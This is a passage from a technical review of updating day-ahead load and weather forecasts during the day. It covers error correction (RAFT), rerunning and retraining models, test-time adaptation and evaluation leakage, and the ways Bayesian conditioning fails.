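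At Heathrow, the final corrections reduced the RMSE by up to 20%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 by the variance formula. When Schuhen and colleagues stopped correcting 15 hours into the run, the forecast returned to its original accuracy after about five hours. A small gain reappeared 14 to 18 hours after the last reading, when the errors were correlated again.

RMSE and CRPS improved at all 150 sites, especially where the original errors were large. For the run that started at 21:00, the final correction reduced the RMSE of a forecast issued 32 hours earlier by over 40% on average. That reduction corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 between errors two hours apart. Gains were largest at night. On summer mornings, when temperatures quickly become harder to predict, even a correction based on a reading two hours old helped only a little.

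Schuhen and colleagues also tried regressions on several earlier errors and found no improvement, because the newest reading always contained the most useful information. In the running example, too, the morning error has a gain of zero for the evening once the noon error is known. A bias shared by all hours would have made the older errors useful, as in the filter example, but the calibration on the previous 40 days had probably removed most of any such bias.

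### An older run against a newer one

For the first two hours of a new model run, RAFT has no errors from that run to use, so it uses those from the run 24 hours earlier, which helps much less. At Heathrow, the corrected forecast from the 21:00 run was therefore more accurate than the corrected 03:00 run for about two hours after the newer run started, but the newer run was better after 06:00. The same happened after the other runs, except the one at 15:00, which was among the best from its first hour. Schuhen and colleagues suggest that a weather service using RAFT could delay the switch to each new run.

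Schuhen's doctoral thesis, *Statistical post-processing of weather forecast ensembles* (2020), compared the corrected 21:00 run with the first six hours of each newer run, which were calibrated but not corrected. The corrected older run had the lower temperature error throughout its 36 hours, and only the start of the 15:00 run came close. For wind speed, a corrected 15:00 run was clearly better than the newer runs for 18 hours, and the gap then narrowed.

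This comparison favours the older run, because each of its forecasts used a reading from two hours before, while the newer runs were up to six hours old. However, the study also ignores the time needed to compute a new run, when only the older one is available, and this favours the newer runs. Majumdar and Bishop's updated ensembles seldom beat a new run, but they used artificial observations over the Pacific to correct forecasts a day or more old. A thermometer at the site is far more informative about the next hour or two.

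### The cost of moving only the mean

RAFT moves the mean and leaves the variance unchanged. In the running example, this would give a noon forecast of 14.4 with a standard deviation of 2 instead of the correct 1.2, so an interval meant to contain 84.6% of outcomes would contain 98% of them. The excess spread would have little effect on the average CRPS, which would be 0.73, against 0.68 with the correct spread and 1.13 with no correction.

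In the weather data, the effect was milder. The lowest and highest of 12 ensemble members should enclose the outcome 11 times in 13, or 84.6% of the time. The coverage was:

| Forecast | Share of outcomes inside the 84.6% interval |
|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 52.2% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 79.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble with the mean corrected by RAFT | 87.3% |

The corrected forecast's coverage is slightly closer to the target, but only because the original intervals were too narrow and the correction reduced the errors without narrowing the intervals. For normal errors, a coverage of 79.3% means that the typical error was about 13% larger than the stated standard deviation. After the correction, it was about 7% smaller. If the original intervals had been the right width, the corrected ones would have been clearly too wide. Schuhen and colleagues also tried updating the variance along with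 the mean, but this did not improve the forecasts further.

### Correcting every ensemble member

In a follow-up study of wind speed at 152 sites, Schuhen (2020, *Order of operation for multi-stage post-processing of ensemble wind forecast trajectories*) tested a method that also changes the spread. It draws 12 members from the calibrated distribution and corrects each by its own error, with its own regression, instead of correcting the mean. The update has the same form as the ensemble Kalman update for an exact reading, except that the gains come from past forecast errors rather than the current ensemble.

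Both versions use ensemble copula coupling to restore the dependence between hours. This method puts the values for each hour in the same rank order as the original ensemble members. The table shows the results for the final corrections, with wind speeds in knots. Lower is better for all four measures. The variogram score is particularly sensitive to the dependence between hours.

| Forecast | RMSE | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
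|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, not corrected | 3.056 | 1.618 | 12.31 | 812 |
| Mean corrected | 2.713 | 1.445 | 11.18 | 784 |
| Each member corrected | 2.708 | 1.483 | 11.16 | 786 |

Correcting only the mean and correcting the members both reduced the RMSE by 11%. Correcting only the mean gave the better CRPS because the calibrated wind forecasts also started out slightly too narrow, and correcting the members shrank their spread further with each update. Schuhen attributes this ranking to the Met Office ensemble and recommends correcting the members when the original forecast has other faults or when users need realistic trajectories.

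Reordering, which restores the dependence between hours, matters more than the choice between the two versions. When Schuhen corrected the mean without reordering, the variogram score was 899, worse than for the uncorrected trajectories. Wind corrections lasted longer than those for temperature at Heathrow. When they stopped 15 hours into the run, the forecast kept an advantage for about ten more hours.

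Frequent corrections could have made successive forecasts for the same hour fluctuate. Schuhen's thesis checked this for temperature by counting the updates that increased the error or reversed its sign, ignoring changes within 1°C. Such updates were no more frequent in the corrected forecasts than in the calibrated ones at any site, and less frequent than in the raw ensemble at almost all sites.

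### Weekly temperatures over a season

The same regression works less well when the forecast steps are longer and past cases are few. *Trajectory adjustment of lagged seasonal forecast ensembles* (Thorarinsdottir, Schuhen and Lenkoski, 2020) applies it to the Met Office's forecasts of weekly mean temperature in Europe from May to September, using 23 years of data. Without correction, each run beat the long-term average for that week (the climatology) only in its first two weeks. From the third week on, its RMSE was 5 to 15% higher than the climatology's.

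Corrections made one week ahead always improved the original run and made it about as good as the climatology, but they affected only the next one to three weeks. The significance test that had set the adjustment periods for hourly temperatures produced unrealistically long ones here. With so few seasons, chance correlations can pass the test and make the forecast worse, so Thorarinsdottir and colleagues set the periods by hand. For monthly means, the correlations between errors changed sign from one month to the next, and Schuhen found almost no gain from correcting them.

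Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also corrected the climatology by the previous week's error. The corrected climatology was 5 to 10% better than the plain one, and from the eighth week on it was about as good as a combination of all the corrected model runs. At that range, most of the skill came from the latest observation rather than the weather model.

### Learning the shares for a whole horizon

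When a model issues a new forecast at every time step, each new reading reveals several errors, because the forecasts made one step ago, two steps ago and so on all covered that moment. *Look Back, Correct Forward* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses all these errors to correct the next forecast without changing the model. A regression predicts the errors of the coming steps from them, and is updated each time the readings for every step of a past forecast have arrived. The method then multiplies the correction by a factor between 0 and 1, estimated on later data than the regression was fitted to. A small neural network predicts part of the remaining error.

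In an experiment on weather data with DLinear, a simple linear forecasting model, adding the recent errors directly to the forecast, without the regression, raised the mean squared error by 63%. By the variance formula, this suggests an average correlation of only about 0.2 between the recent errors and the errors they were meant to correct. Using learned shares instead cut the mean squared error by 15%, and adding a smoothed strength brought the reduction to 18%.

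Across five models and nine datasets, the method reduced error by 4.2% on average. The gains were largest for weaker models. On solar data, error fell by 17% for DLinear but by less than 2% for iTransformer, a stronger model. With five pretrained models, the method improved forecasts on 68 to 80 of 92 tasks.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways of estimating the regression as data arrive, using three models and four datasets:

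| How the regression learns | Change in mean squared error | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| All past errors, weighted equally | −9.7% | 81% |
| All past errors, older ones counting less | −5.4% | 58% |
| Only a recent window of errors | +7.1% | 46% |
| One small adjustment after each new error | +26.4% | 0% |

The latest errors are the best inputs for a correction, but a long history is better for estimating how much of those errors to carry forward. However, an estimate based on all past errors adapts slowly if the relationship between recent and later errors changes abruptly. A day-ahead forecaster who issues one forecast a day also has fewer errors to work with, since each reading tests only one forecast.

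A model's errors can stay correlated even if it takes in each new reading, as DeepAR does. *TEFL* (2026) proves that this can happen when the readings are noisy and the series evolves nonlinearly, even if the predictor is given the true process. This can only apply to predictors that don't make full use of the past, because a forecast that is the conditional mean given every earlier reading has uncorrelated one-step errors.

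### Corrections compared with a conditioned distribution

For a Gaussian forecast and a single reading, regression gives the same result as conditioning. The results differ when the forecaster uses a fixed shift or keeps the old spread. For example, the fading correction in the Texas wind test matched the accuracy of the similar-days forecast at noon but was less well calibrated.

Bölat and colleagues object that simple corrections treat each hour separately, which matters most for totals. In the running example, a forecaster who corrected noon and evening with separate regressions and treated the remaining errors as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 1.95 for the total of the two periods, when it is really 2.47. Also estimating the covariance of the regression residuals from past days avoids this understatement and takes no more data than the regressions.

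Another way is to generate the remaining hours one at a time. Zheng and Sun draw the next error from its distribution given several recent errors, treat the draw as an observation, and move on to the next hour. Repeating this process many times produces trajectories that preserve the dependence between hours.

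## Running the model again and retraining it

Conditioning and error correction do not change the forecasting model. A forecaster can also run the model again or retrain it, and people use "updating" for at least four ways of doing this.

| Operation | What changes | What it needs | What it can use that conditioning can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-inference | Only the inputs | The trained model and newer readings or weather forecasts | New external inputs |
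| A separate model for each update time | The model that issues the forecast | An archive of past days, with the inputs as they stood at that hour | Dependence between morning and afternoon that the day-ahead model never learned |
| Partial parameter updates during use | A few parameters, often in a small add-on | Past forecasts whose outcomes have arrived | Slow drift in the level or scale of the errors |
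| Full retraining | All parameters | The whole archive and the most computing time | Changed relations, such as the effect of new rooftop solar panels on noon load |

*Model Estimation for Solar Generation Forecasting using Cloud Cover Data* (2019) uses a notation that distinguishes rerunning a model from retraining it. It writes a forecast as P(j | k; q), where j is the hour being forecast, k is the time of the latest weather forecast and q is the time of the latest parameter estimate. A forecast for 18:00 today issued at 6:00 yesterday has k = 6:00 yesterday. Rerunning the model at 10:00 today moves k forward by 28 hours and leaves q unchanged, while retraining updates q.

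### Rerunning the model with newer inputs

If a model generates each hour from the hours before it, entering the morning's readings and generating the rest of the day is the same as conditioning the forecast on those readings.

Other networks output a whole day at once from a fixed window of past readings, such as the last week. At 10:00, the forecaster moves the window forward by ten hours, gets a forecast that runs until 10:00 tomorrow, and keeps the first 14 hours. This works only if the training data included windows ending at 10:00. A network trained only on windows ending at midnight has learned to start its forecast with the load just after midnight, so at 10:00 it may predict a night-time load for the late morning.

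The best reason to rerun a model is a new weather forecast. Suppose the model adds 0.5 gigawatts for each extra degree, and the 9:00 weather forecast is warmer than last night's by 2 degrees for the morning, 3 for noon and 2 for the evening. Rerunning the model raises the three forecasts from 10, 12 and 11 gigawatts to 11, 13.5 and 12. The morning reading of 13 is now 2 above its forecast instead of 3, because the warmer weather accounts for a third of the surprise. Conditioning the new forecast on the remaining surprise, with the old gains, gives 15.1 at noon and 13.28 in the evening. Using the original surprise of 3 would give 15.9 and 13.92, which counts the effect of the warmer morning twice.

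Even the old gains are probably too high here. They come from day-ahead errors, which include the weather mistakes that the new forecast has removed. The forecaster should instead estimate the gains from past reruns at the same hour. A forecaster who can't rerun the model could treat the change in the temperature forecast as one more reading and condition on it. That would require an archive of past changes and the load errors that followed them.

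New readings alone are a poor substitute for new weather information at longer horizons. *Intra-day Solar and Power Forecast for Optimization of Intraday Market Participation* (2025) reruns an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, during the day to forecast hourly sunlight at a solar plant. On days with little cloud, the forecasts followed the measurements so closely that repeated runs were unnecessary. At later horizons, the American global weather model was more accurate, with average percentage errors of 10% to 16% for the last predictions, against 21% to 32% for the LSTM.

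### Pretrained models that take the readings as context

A pretrained forecasting model learns from a large collection of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. The forecaster supplies the recent history as context, and the model continues it. The technical report *Chronos-2* (2025) describes such a model, which can also take related series and external inputs such as temperature. The model beat earlier pretrained models on three benchmarks, by a particularly large margin on tasks with external inputs.

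To revise a load forecast at 10:00, the forecaster adds the morning's readings to the context, replaces the old temperature forecast with the new one and runs the model again. According to a later guide, *Chronos-2* (2026), the model accepts up to 8,192 past steps and forecasts 100 series in under a second on a mid-range graphics processor. That context covers 341 days of hourly data but only 28 days of five-minute data. If the relation between temperature and load changed a month ago, the hourly context includes many examples of the new relation, and the model may adapt to it without any change to its parameters.

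A rerun of this kind gives better hourly distributions but not necessarily a joint distribution across hours. Chronos now outputs hourly quantiles, so a forecaster who needs the distribution of the afternoon's total still has to add a copula. The benchmarks also compare models with each other and don't measure how much one model's forecast for the evening improves between midnight and 10:00.

Pretraining also complicates testing. *TS-Arena* (2025) points out that a model may have trained on series that overlap in time with the test series and are correlated with them. If the training data include one region's load during a heatwave, a test on the neighbouring region in the same week is partly a test of memory. The paper proposes a live platform that records every forecast before the outcome occurs.

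### A separate model for each update time

Another option is to train a separate model for each update time. The 10:00 model learns from past days, with readings up to 10:00 as inputs and the afternoon as the target. If the day-ahead joint distribution is right, this has no advantage, because applying Bayes' rule to the same readings already gives the best forecast. Separate models help when the joint distribution is wrong or missing, for example because the day-ahead model produces only hourly quantiles.

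Fitting one regression for each pair of update time and remaining hour takes 276 regressions for an hourly day and 4,560 for a quarter-hourly day. RAFT, the Met Office temperature correction, works this way with very small models. Larger models need more upkeep, because every change to the inputs means retraining and checking all of them.

Each past day also provides only one example for each update time. The next table shows how much having to estimate the regression raises the expected squared error, assuming Gaussian errors.

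| Inputs to the regression | 30 past days | 365 past days |
|---|---|---|
| The latest error only | 7% | 0.6% |
| All ten hourly errors up to 10:00 | 61% | 3% |

A year of data is enough for a simple regression, but a month is not enough for one with ten inputs, and a neural network has far more parameters than either. A single model that takes the update time as an input can learn from every cut-off at once, but ten cut-offs from the same day still cover only one day's weather.

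Separately trained models may also be inconsistent with each other. In the three-period day, conditioning gives a noon mean of 12 + 0.8 × (morning − 10). Averaged over the day-ahead distribution of the morning value, this is 12, the original noon forecast. Suppose a separate model instead gives 12.5 + 0.7 × (morning − 10), which averages 12.5. A forecaster who trusted both models would know the evening before that the revision would raise the noon forecast by 0.5 on average, and should already have raised it. The variance of the revised mean and the remaining variance must also add up to the original variance. Under conditioning they do, since 0.8² × 4 = 2.56 and 1.44 add up to 4.

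A contradiction like this can be useful. If the morning model is the accurate one, the gap of 0.5 is a bias in the day-ahead forecast, and the forecaster can correct it there.

### Adjusting a few parameters during use

Partial updates change a small set of parameters as outcomes arrive. The simplest version multiplies the model's forecast f by a weight w, which starts at 1, and corrects w after every outcome by recursive least squares:

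gain = P f / (λ + f² P)

new w = old w + gain × (outcome − w f)

P is the uncertainty about w, which shrinks as evidence comes in. The forgetting factor λ is at most 1, and lower values give older outcomes less weight. With λ = 0.99, the filter has an effective memory of about 100 steps. Suppose P = 0.001, λ = 1, and the noon outcome is 14 after a forecast of 12. The gain is 0.0105, w rises from 1 to 1.021, and the next noon forecast of 12 becomes 12.25. If each hour has its own weight, the noon outcome improves tomorrow's noon forecast but not this evening's forecast.

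Researchers have recently developed neural versions under the name test-time adaptation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation*, introduced a method called TAFAS that tries to use the observed part of a forecast before the rest has arrived. It leaves the original model unchanged and adds one small module before it and another after it. Each module computes:

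output = x + tanh(α) × (Wx + b)

The vector x is the input window or the forecast for one variable. The method adjusts W, b and α. W and b start at zero, so at first the modules change nothing. The procedure has four steps.

1. Find the length of the main cycle in the recent readings, such as 24 hours.
2. Wait until one full cycle of the forecast has been observed.
3. Adjust the modules to reduce the squared error on that cycle and on an older group of forecasts whose outcomes are all known.
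4. Recompute the forecasts and replace the values for times that are still in the future.

Kim and colleagues tested this on seven datasets with six forecasting models. For iTransformer and DLinear, the mean squared error fell by about 5% at horizons of 336 steps and about 6% at 720 steps. The gains with pretrained models were larger. On ETTm1, a dataset of quarter-hourly readings from an electricity transformer, the error of an earlier Chronos model fell from 1.385 to 0.761 for forecasts one day ahead. But DLinear, a simple linear model trained on that dataset, had an error of 0.371 without adaptation.

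Updating the model's internal layers was riskier than adding modules to it. In a test with iTransformer on hourly data, updating the encoder raised the error from 0.786 to 0.840, while TAFAS, which adds modules, reduced it to 0.704. Kim and colleagues suggest that updating the internal layers overwrites what the model learned in training.

The wait in step 2 is a serious limitation for a day-ahead load forecast. With hourly data and a daily cycle, the method waits 24 hours, by which time the day is over. It is better suited to forecasts of several days or weeks than to a revision at 10:00.

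Several later methods keep the original model unchanged but differ in what they adjust or how quickly. *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues, 2025) introduces PETSA, which uses modules with fewer parameters. *COSA* (Im and Kwon, 2026) corrects only the model's output. DynaTTA, from *Shift-Aware Test Time Adaptation and Benchmarking for Time-Series Forecasting*, adapts faster or slower depending on how far recent errors and inputs have shifted.

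Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, adjust only the scaling parameters inside the network, using recent inputs without their outcomes. This reduced errors on data to which they had added a gradual drift. On daily share prices and exchange rates, simply updating the network's running averages was the safest choice, and more aggressive adaptation sometimes worsened the results.

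### Tests that use the future

The outcomes for a 24-hour forecast issued at 10:00 aren't all known until 10:00 the next day. A test that lets the model learn from the whole forecast at 11:00 uses data from 23 hours that haven't happened yet. Many earlier tests of online forecasting did this at every step.

Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, measured the effect of letting a method learn from outcomes before they would be known. To prevent this, they released each forecast's outcomes only after a set delay, at least as long as the forecast horizon of 24 steps. One of the simplest methods they tested adds a running average of recent errors to the forecast. On ETTh2, a dataset of hourly transformer readings, its squared error was up to 110% higher with the delay than when outcomes leaked early. The method appeared to beat a forecast that repeats the last reading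 when outcomes leaked, but lost to it with the delay.

They then ran the released code for TAFAS, PETSA, COSA and DynaTTA under the same rule. All four methods adapted versions of PatchTST, a neural forecaster, that had been trained with the recipe in the COSA code. The table shows squared errors on standardised data at the shortest honest delay. The seasonal forecast repeats the value from one cycle earlier, usually the same time the day before.

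| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal forecast | 0.96 | 1.48 | 1.77 | 6.46 | 0.783 |
| Original model, no adaptation | 1.52 | 1.37 | 0.66 | 4.76 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.66 | 4.81 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.50 | 1.44 | 0.79 | 6.62 | 0.460 |
| COSA | 1.02 | 1.73 | 0.65 | 5.52 | 0.412 |
| DynaTTA | 0.62 | 1.49 | 0.70 | 5.46 | not run |
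| Recursive least squares | 0.66 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 4.76 | 0.410 |
| Online linear forecaster, blended with the original | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.61 | not run | not run |

Adaptation clearly helped on ETTm1, where the original model was less accurate than repeating yesterday's values. On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant gain for any of the four neural methods was 0.5%, for TAFAS on road traffic. On the electricity data, all four methods were significantly worse than the original model.

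The last two rows are much simpler methods. The recursive least squares method runs six filters with different forgetting factors and takes the median of their forecasts and the original. Fentazi and colleagues also tried using only the filter with the best recent record, but this usually did much worse because outcomes arrived late, and a filter could stay in use for up to 24 steps after it had started to fail. The linear forecaster predicts from the last 96 readings and refits itself as outcomes arrive. Its forecast is then combined with the original model's, with weights based on their recent errors. It had the lowest error on all three datasets where it ran, although on the weather data its advantage over the original model could have been due to chance.

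Real meter data often arrive late, and longer delays led to worse results on ETTh2. With a delay of four horizons between issuing a forecast and learning from its outcomes, the median of the filters and all four neural methods had higher errors than the original model. The blended linear forecaster did about as well as the original because it gave that model more weight as its own forecasts got worse.

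Computing time hardly matters for an hourly update. On the transformer data, COSA took about 0.6 seconds each time it adapted, DynaTTA about 0.15 seconds, and the filters 0.00006 seconds. A bigger concern is that adapting a model can make a good forecast worse without the forecaster noticing, so a forecaster who does it should keep scoring the unadapted version too.

Researchers don't always agree on what counts as leakage. Fentazi and colleagues describe COSA's original test as free of leakage, but Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, show that COSA's updates can use outcomes from times that later forecasts are meant to predict. With a 96-step horizon, the outcomes used to update on one group of forecasts can cover 95 of the 96 steps in the next forecast. Wang, Xu and colleagues recommend learning only from forecasts whose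 outcomes have all arrived.

### How often a model needs retraining

Retraining at 10:00 to include the morning's readings would change almost nothing, because ten hourly readings add about 0.1% to a year of data. The forecaster could give them more weight, but they contain little independent information. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.8, ten readings estimate a constant bias no more precisely than two independent readings would.

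Retraining matters when the relation between inputs and load has changed. Suppose households have installed solar panels since the last training, and the noon load on sunny days is now 2 gigawatts lower. The panels produce little in the early morning, so the morning reading is 10 gigawatts, as forecast. Conditioning on that reading leaves the noon forecast at 12, but the actual load is 10. Retraining on recent weeks would fit the model to the new relation. Correcting each day's noon forecast for recent noon errors would also remove much of the bias, but it would overcorrect on cloudy days.

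Studies of how often to retrain use schedules of days, weeks or months. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, tested models that each forecast a single series, using large sets of monthly and daily data. Re-estimating some parameters while keeping the form of the model gave accuracy similar to or better than that of a full update at every review, with much less computation. They report similar conclusions for popular machine-learning methods.

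Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten types of model that learn from thousands of series at once. The data were daily sales of 28,298 products at Walmart stores and weekly sales of 15,053 products from other retailers. The models forecast a year of sales, with retraining schedules from every week to never. Without any retraining, the error of the point forecasts rose by less than 5% for nearly all the models.

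Without retraining, the probabilistic forecasts got worse faster than the point forecasts. On the daily data, their quantile score worsened steadily as retraining became less frequent, by up to 5 or 6%, though the differences were not statistically significant for retraining intervals of up to about a month. Zanotti found that the best interval for each daily series was typically about two weeks for the distribution and three to four weeks for the point forecast. He chose these intervals in hindsight from ten options, so chance played some part in the results.

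Retraining monthly instead of weekly often saved about 75% of the computing time. Zanotti estimates that weekly retraining on daily data costs a retailer the size of Walmart about $750,000 for a billion combinations of product and store, or less than a tenth of a cent per series. A grid operator with a few hundred series can save little on computing, and its main expense in retraining is the staff time for checking each new model before it goes into use.

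Frequent retraining can also make forecasts change without good reason. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that when models fitted to many series at once were retrained less often, their forecasts were no less stable and may have been more stable. Models fitted to one series at a time were more sensitive to how often they were retrained.

Zanotti acknowledges that the retail data had no major changes in demand patterns, and results differ on other data. In *Demand Forecasting for Platelet Usage* (2021), retraining an ARIMA model every day halved its percentage error, while a random forest and an LSTM benefited less. In many software packages, refitting an ARIMA model also gives it the new readings, so some of this gain may have come from newer inputs rather than better parameters.

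How a model is trained can matter more than how often it is retrained. Fentazi and colleagues trained PatchTST in two ways on the same electricity data and got squared errors of 119.6 and 4.76. That difference is far larger than any the adaptation methods made.

### Comparisons with conditioning

No published experiment seems to have compared conditioning, rerunning and retraining the same day-ahead model on the same days. Bölat and colleagues compared their method only with the unrevised forecast. A proper test would evaluate all the versions on the same remaining hours at several update times, using CRPS and PIT values. It would also include a rerun with the old weather forecast, to separate the value of new readings from that of new weather information.

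The closest evidence on rerunning a model comes from weather forecasting. An older run corrected with local readings was more accurate than newer runs for the first few hours, but shifted ensembles were usually less accurate than a rerun.

Wang, Xu and colleagues compared two ways of using the same new readings. In the first, TAFAS used up to 96 new readings to adjust its modules, then revised a forecast it had already issued. In the second, the model took those readings as ordinary inputs to a later forecast. Where the two forecasts covered the same future times, the later one was generally more accurate. Many forecasts issued when only some of the new readings were available as inputs also matched or beat the revised one. This held across several datasets, horizons and models.

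The result is a problem for the usual tests of TAFAS, which compare its revised forecasts with those the original model made before the new readings arrived. Part of the measured improvement comes from the newer data, a gain that rerunning the original model would also have provided. The result suggests that a forecaster at 10:00 should use the morning's readings as input before using them as training data. It doesn't show whether rerunning is better than conditioning, since both use the readings without changing any parameters.

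Jiao, Aue and Ombao (2019), in *Functional time series prediction under partial observation of the future curve*, describe a method close to conditioning. They forecast the complete day from previous days, then use past forecast errors to predict the afternoon's error from the morning's. In their simulations, this combination could achieve a lower mean squared error than existing methods. They also applied it to air pollution in Graz and to road traffic.

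They criticise both approaches Shang used for the Graz data. Regressing the afternoon on the morning leaves out information from previous days. Block moving, which redefines the day and forecasts the next complete block, leaves out the relation between morning and afternoon within a day. In the three-period example, a block that ends with this morning also contains yesterday's noon and evening. If the forecasts for those two periods had no error, a model with a single pattern that is equal in all periods averages the morning's surprise of 3 down to 1. The afternoon forecast then reflects only a third of the surprise, even though the new reading is in the data and the model has been refitted.

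## How conditioning fails, how to detect it and what repairs it

If the day-ahead distribution is right and the readings are accurate, the conditioned forecast is right too, because Bayes' rule is exact. A bad revision therefore points to a wrong distribution or a wrong reading. A revision can also be sound but less accurate than it could be, when the forecaster has information that the readings don't contain.

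### Correlations that are too strong

In the three-period day, suppose the forecaster's covariance matrix has a correlation of 0.8 between the morning and noon errors, but the true correlation is 0.3. Each hourly forecast is right, so hourly calibration checks don't detect the error. The forecaster moves the noon forecast by 0.8 times the morning surprise, when the best multiple is 0.3. By the variance rule for corrected forecasts, this leaves an error variance of 4 × (1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.3) = 4.64.

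| Correlation the forecaster uses | True correlation | Stated standard deviation for noon | Actual standard deviation of the error | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.15 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.91 | 1.56 | 96% |

The overconfident revision is worse than no revision, raising the average CRPS from 1.13 to 1.29 and the negative log-likelihood from 2.11 to 2.71. The opposite mistake, using a correlation of 0.3 when the true value is 0.8, still improves the forecast and only makes the interval too wide. When a correlation is uncertain, the lower value is therefore the safer choice.

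Small errors in the correlation between neighbouring hours grow with distance. Suppose the matrix has a correlation of 0.95 between consecutive hours, falling by the same factor with each further hour, and the true figure is 0.85. One hour ahead, the revision reduces the error almost as much as the best possible revision would. From the seventh hour on, the gain is more than twice the true correlation, and the revision makes the forecast worse than leaving it unchanged.

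Such a matrix can easily arise when a forecaster estimates one matrix for the whole year. In the load data of Gioia and colleagues, the link between morning and evening was much weaker in March than in August, so a whole-year matrix would exaggerate it in spring. An old bias in the archive also exaggerates correlations. If the errors have a true variance of 4 and a true correlation of 0.3, but every past error also includes the same 2 gigawatts of bias, the average products of the errors give a variance of 4 + 4 = 8 and a covariance of 1.2 + 4 = 5.2. The estimated gain is then 5.2/8 = 0.65. Once the forecaster removes the bias from the forecasts, using that gain makes the noon forecast slightly worse than not revising it.

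### The same bias every morning

Suppose a new data centre adds 2 gigawatts to the load all day, and the forecaster trained the model before the centre opened. The morning surprise now averages 2 gigawatts. Conditioning raises the noon forecast by 1.6 on average and the evening forecast by 1.28, which leaves average errors of 0.4 and 0.72. This removes most of the bias later in the day, but the next day-ahead forecast is again 2 gigawatts too low at every hour. Conditioning therefore doesn't help anyone who decides the evening before which power stations to have ready.

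The forecaster could instead estimate the bias by averaging the last 30 morning errors, which gives a standard error of 2/√30 = 0.37 gigawatts if errors on different days are independent. A running bias filter that continues from one day to the next, or retraining on recent data, can then correct the next day-ahead forecast for this bias.

A bias in only some hours is more harmful. Suppose electric cars that charge until mid-morning add 2 gigawatts to the morning load and nothing to the noon load. Conditioning then raises the noon forecast by 1.6 gigawatts on average, although the noon load has not changed. The root-mean-square noon error is √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2 gigawatts, the same as without revision, and the 90% interval contains only 62% of outcomes.

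### A day outside the forecast's range

Bayes' rule rescales probabilities that the day-ahead forecast already contained, so no reading can raise the probability of an outcome that had zero probability the evening before. A Gaussian gives every load some probability, but it can give some kinds of day very little. Suppose a network fault stops several factories in the morning and they make up the lost production later, so that the morning load is 7 and the evening load is 14. Because the example's covariance matrix describes errors that persist, conditioning on the morning lowers the evening forecast from 11 to 9.08, with a standard deviation of 1.54. The actual evening load is 3.2 standard deviations from this updated forecast, compared with 1.5 from the original.

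A forecaster can often notice such a day while it is happening by checking the density that the whole mixture gave to the reading, which is the number that the weight formula divides by. A very low density indicates a bad fit, which the mixture's weights can't show. For the open or closed factory, the density is 0.12 after a morning reading of 9 and 0.0000004 after a reading of 20. Software that only rescales the weights discards the density, so the forecaster should save it.

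For a Gaussian forecast, the corresponding measure is the squared standardised surprise, d. If the forecast is right, d follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of readings. With ten hourly readings, d should exceed 23.2 on only one day in a hundred.

Another precaution is to include a very wide component from the start. Suppose the forecaster gives 95% of the weight to the usual Gaussian and 5% to one with the same means, a standard deviation of 6 and no correlations. After a morning reading of 13, the wide component still has about 5% of the weight, so the revision is almost unchanged. After a reading of 20, its weight rises to 99.9%, and the noon forecast becomes 12 ± 6 instead of 20 ± 1.2. Neither forecast is good, but the wide one reflects how little the forecaster knows.

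### News that the readings do not contain

After a morning reading of 13 gigawatts, the revised forecasts are 14.4 for noon and 12.92 for the evening. Suppose a factory then announces that it will stop a production line before noon, which cuts the load by 2. The forecaster should lower the noon forecast to 12.4. If the noon reading is 12, it is 0.4 below that forecast, and the evening forecast falls by 0.32 to 12.6. If the line won't restart by evening, the evening forecast is lower by another 2, at 10.6.

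A forecaster who hasn't heard the news compares the reading of 12 with 14.4 and lowers the evening forecast by 1.92, to 11.0 gigawatts. The new forecast is nearly right if the line stays off but 1.6 gigawatts too low if it restarts. The forecaster can't tell from noon meter readings which will happen, but could find out by phone.

The most common new information during the day is an updated weather forecast. According to *ATLAS*, a new weather forecast can change a wind or solar forecast substantially, while a new observation of the output has a smaller effect. Updated forecasts are often available. Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski note that the Texas grid operator publishes new ones every hour for the next 168 hours. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026), a study of battery trading in Germany, uses wind and solar forecasts that are updated every hour.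 It subtracts the day-ahead forecast from the latest one, because price movements during the day depend on how the forecast has changed. For load, the study had only the day-ahead forecast from the association of European grid operators.

A forecaster who can't rerun the model can condition on this change together with the readings. Suppose that changes to the noon forecast are unbiased, with a variance of 1.44 and a covariance of 1 with the morning error. Because they are unbiased, their covariance with the original noon error is also 1.44. The Gaussian formula then gives a gain of 0.67 on the morning surprise and 0.54 on the change. If the morning surprise is 3 and the new weather lowers the noon forecast by 1.5, the revised forecast is 13.2 with a standard deviation of 1.05. The morning reading alone gave 14.4 with a standard deviation of 1.2.

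A forecast that ignores news is usually still calibrated, because the archive of past errors includes days with similar news. The calibration tests that follow therefore can't detect the omission. To detect it, the forecaster has to compare the forecast's score with that of a version that uses the news.

### Faulty readings

If a meter reports 0 when the true load is 10, the surprise is −10. The exact Gaussian update then lowers the noon forecast from 12 to 4, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Allowing for ordinary reading error with variance 1 still lowers the forecast to 5.6. The Student-t update widens the interval but moves the centre as far as the Gaussian update does. A faulty reading late in the morning is especially damaging because the most recent reading usually has the largest gain.

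### Scoring each update time and hour separately

An average score over the rest of the day can hide a harmful revision. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 between neighbouring periods and 0.1 between morning and evening, but the forecaster assumes 0.8 and 0.64.

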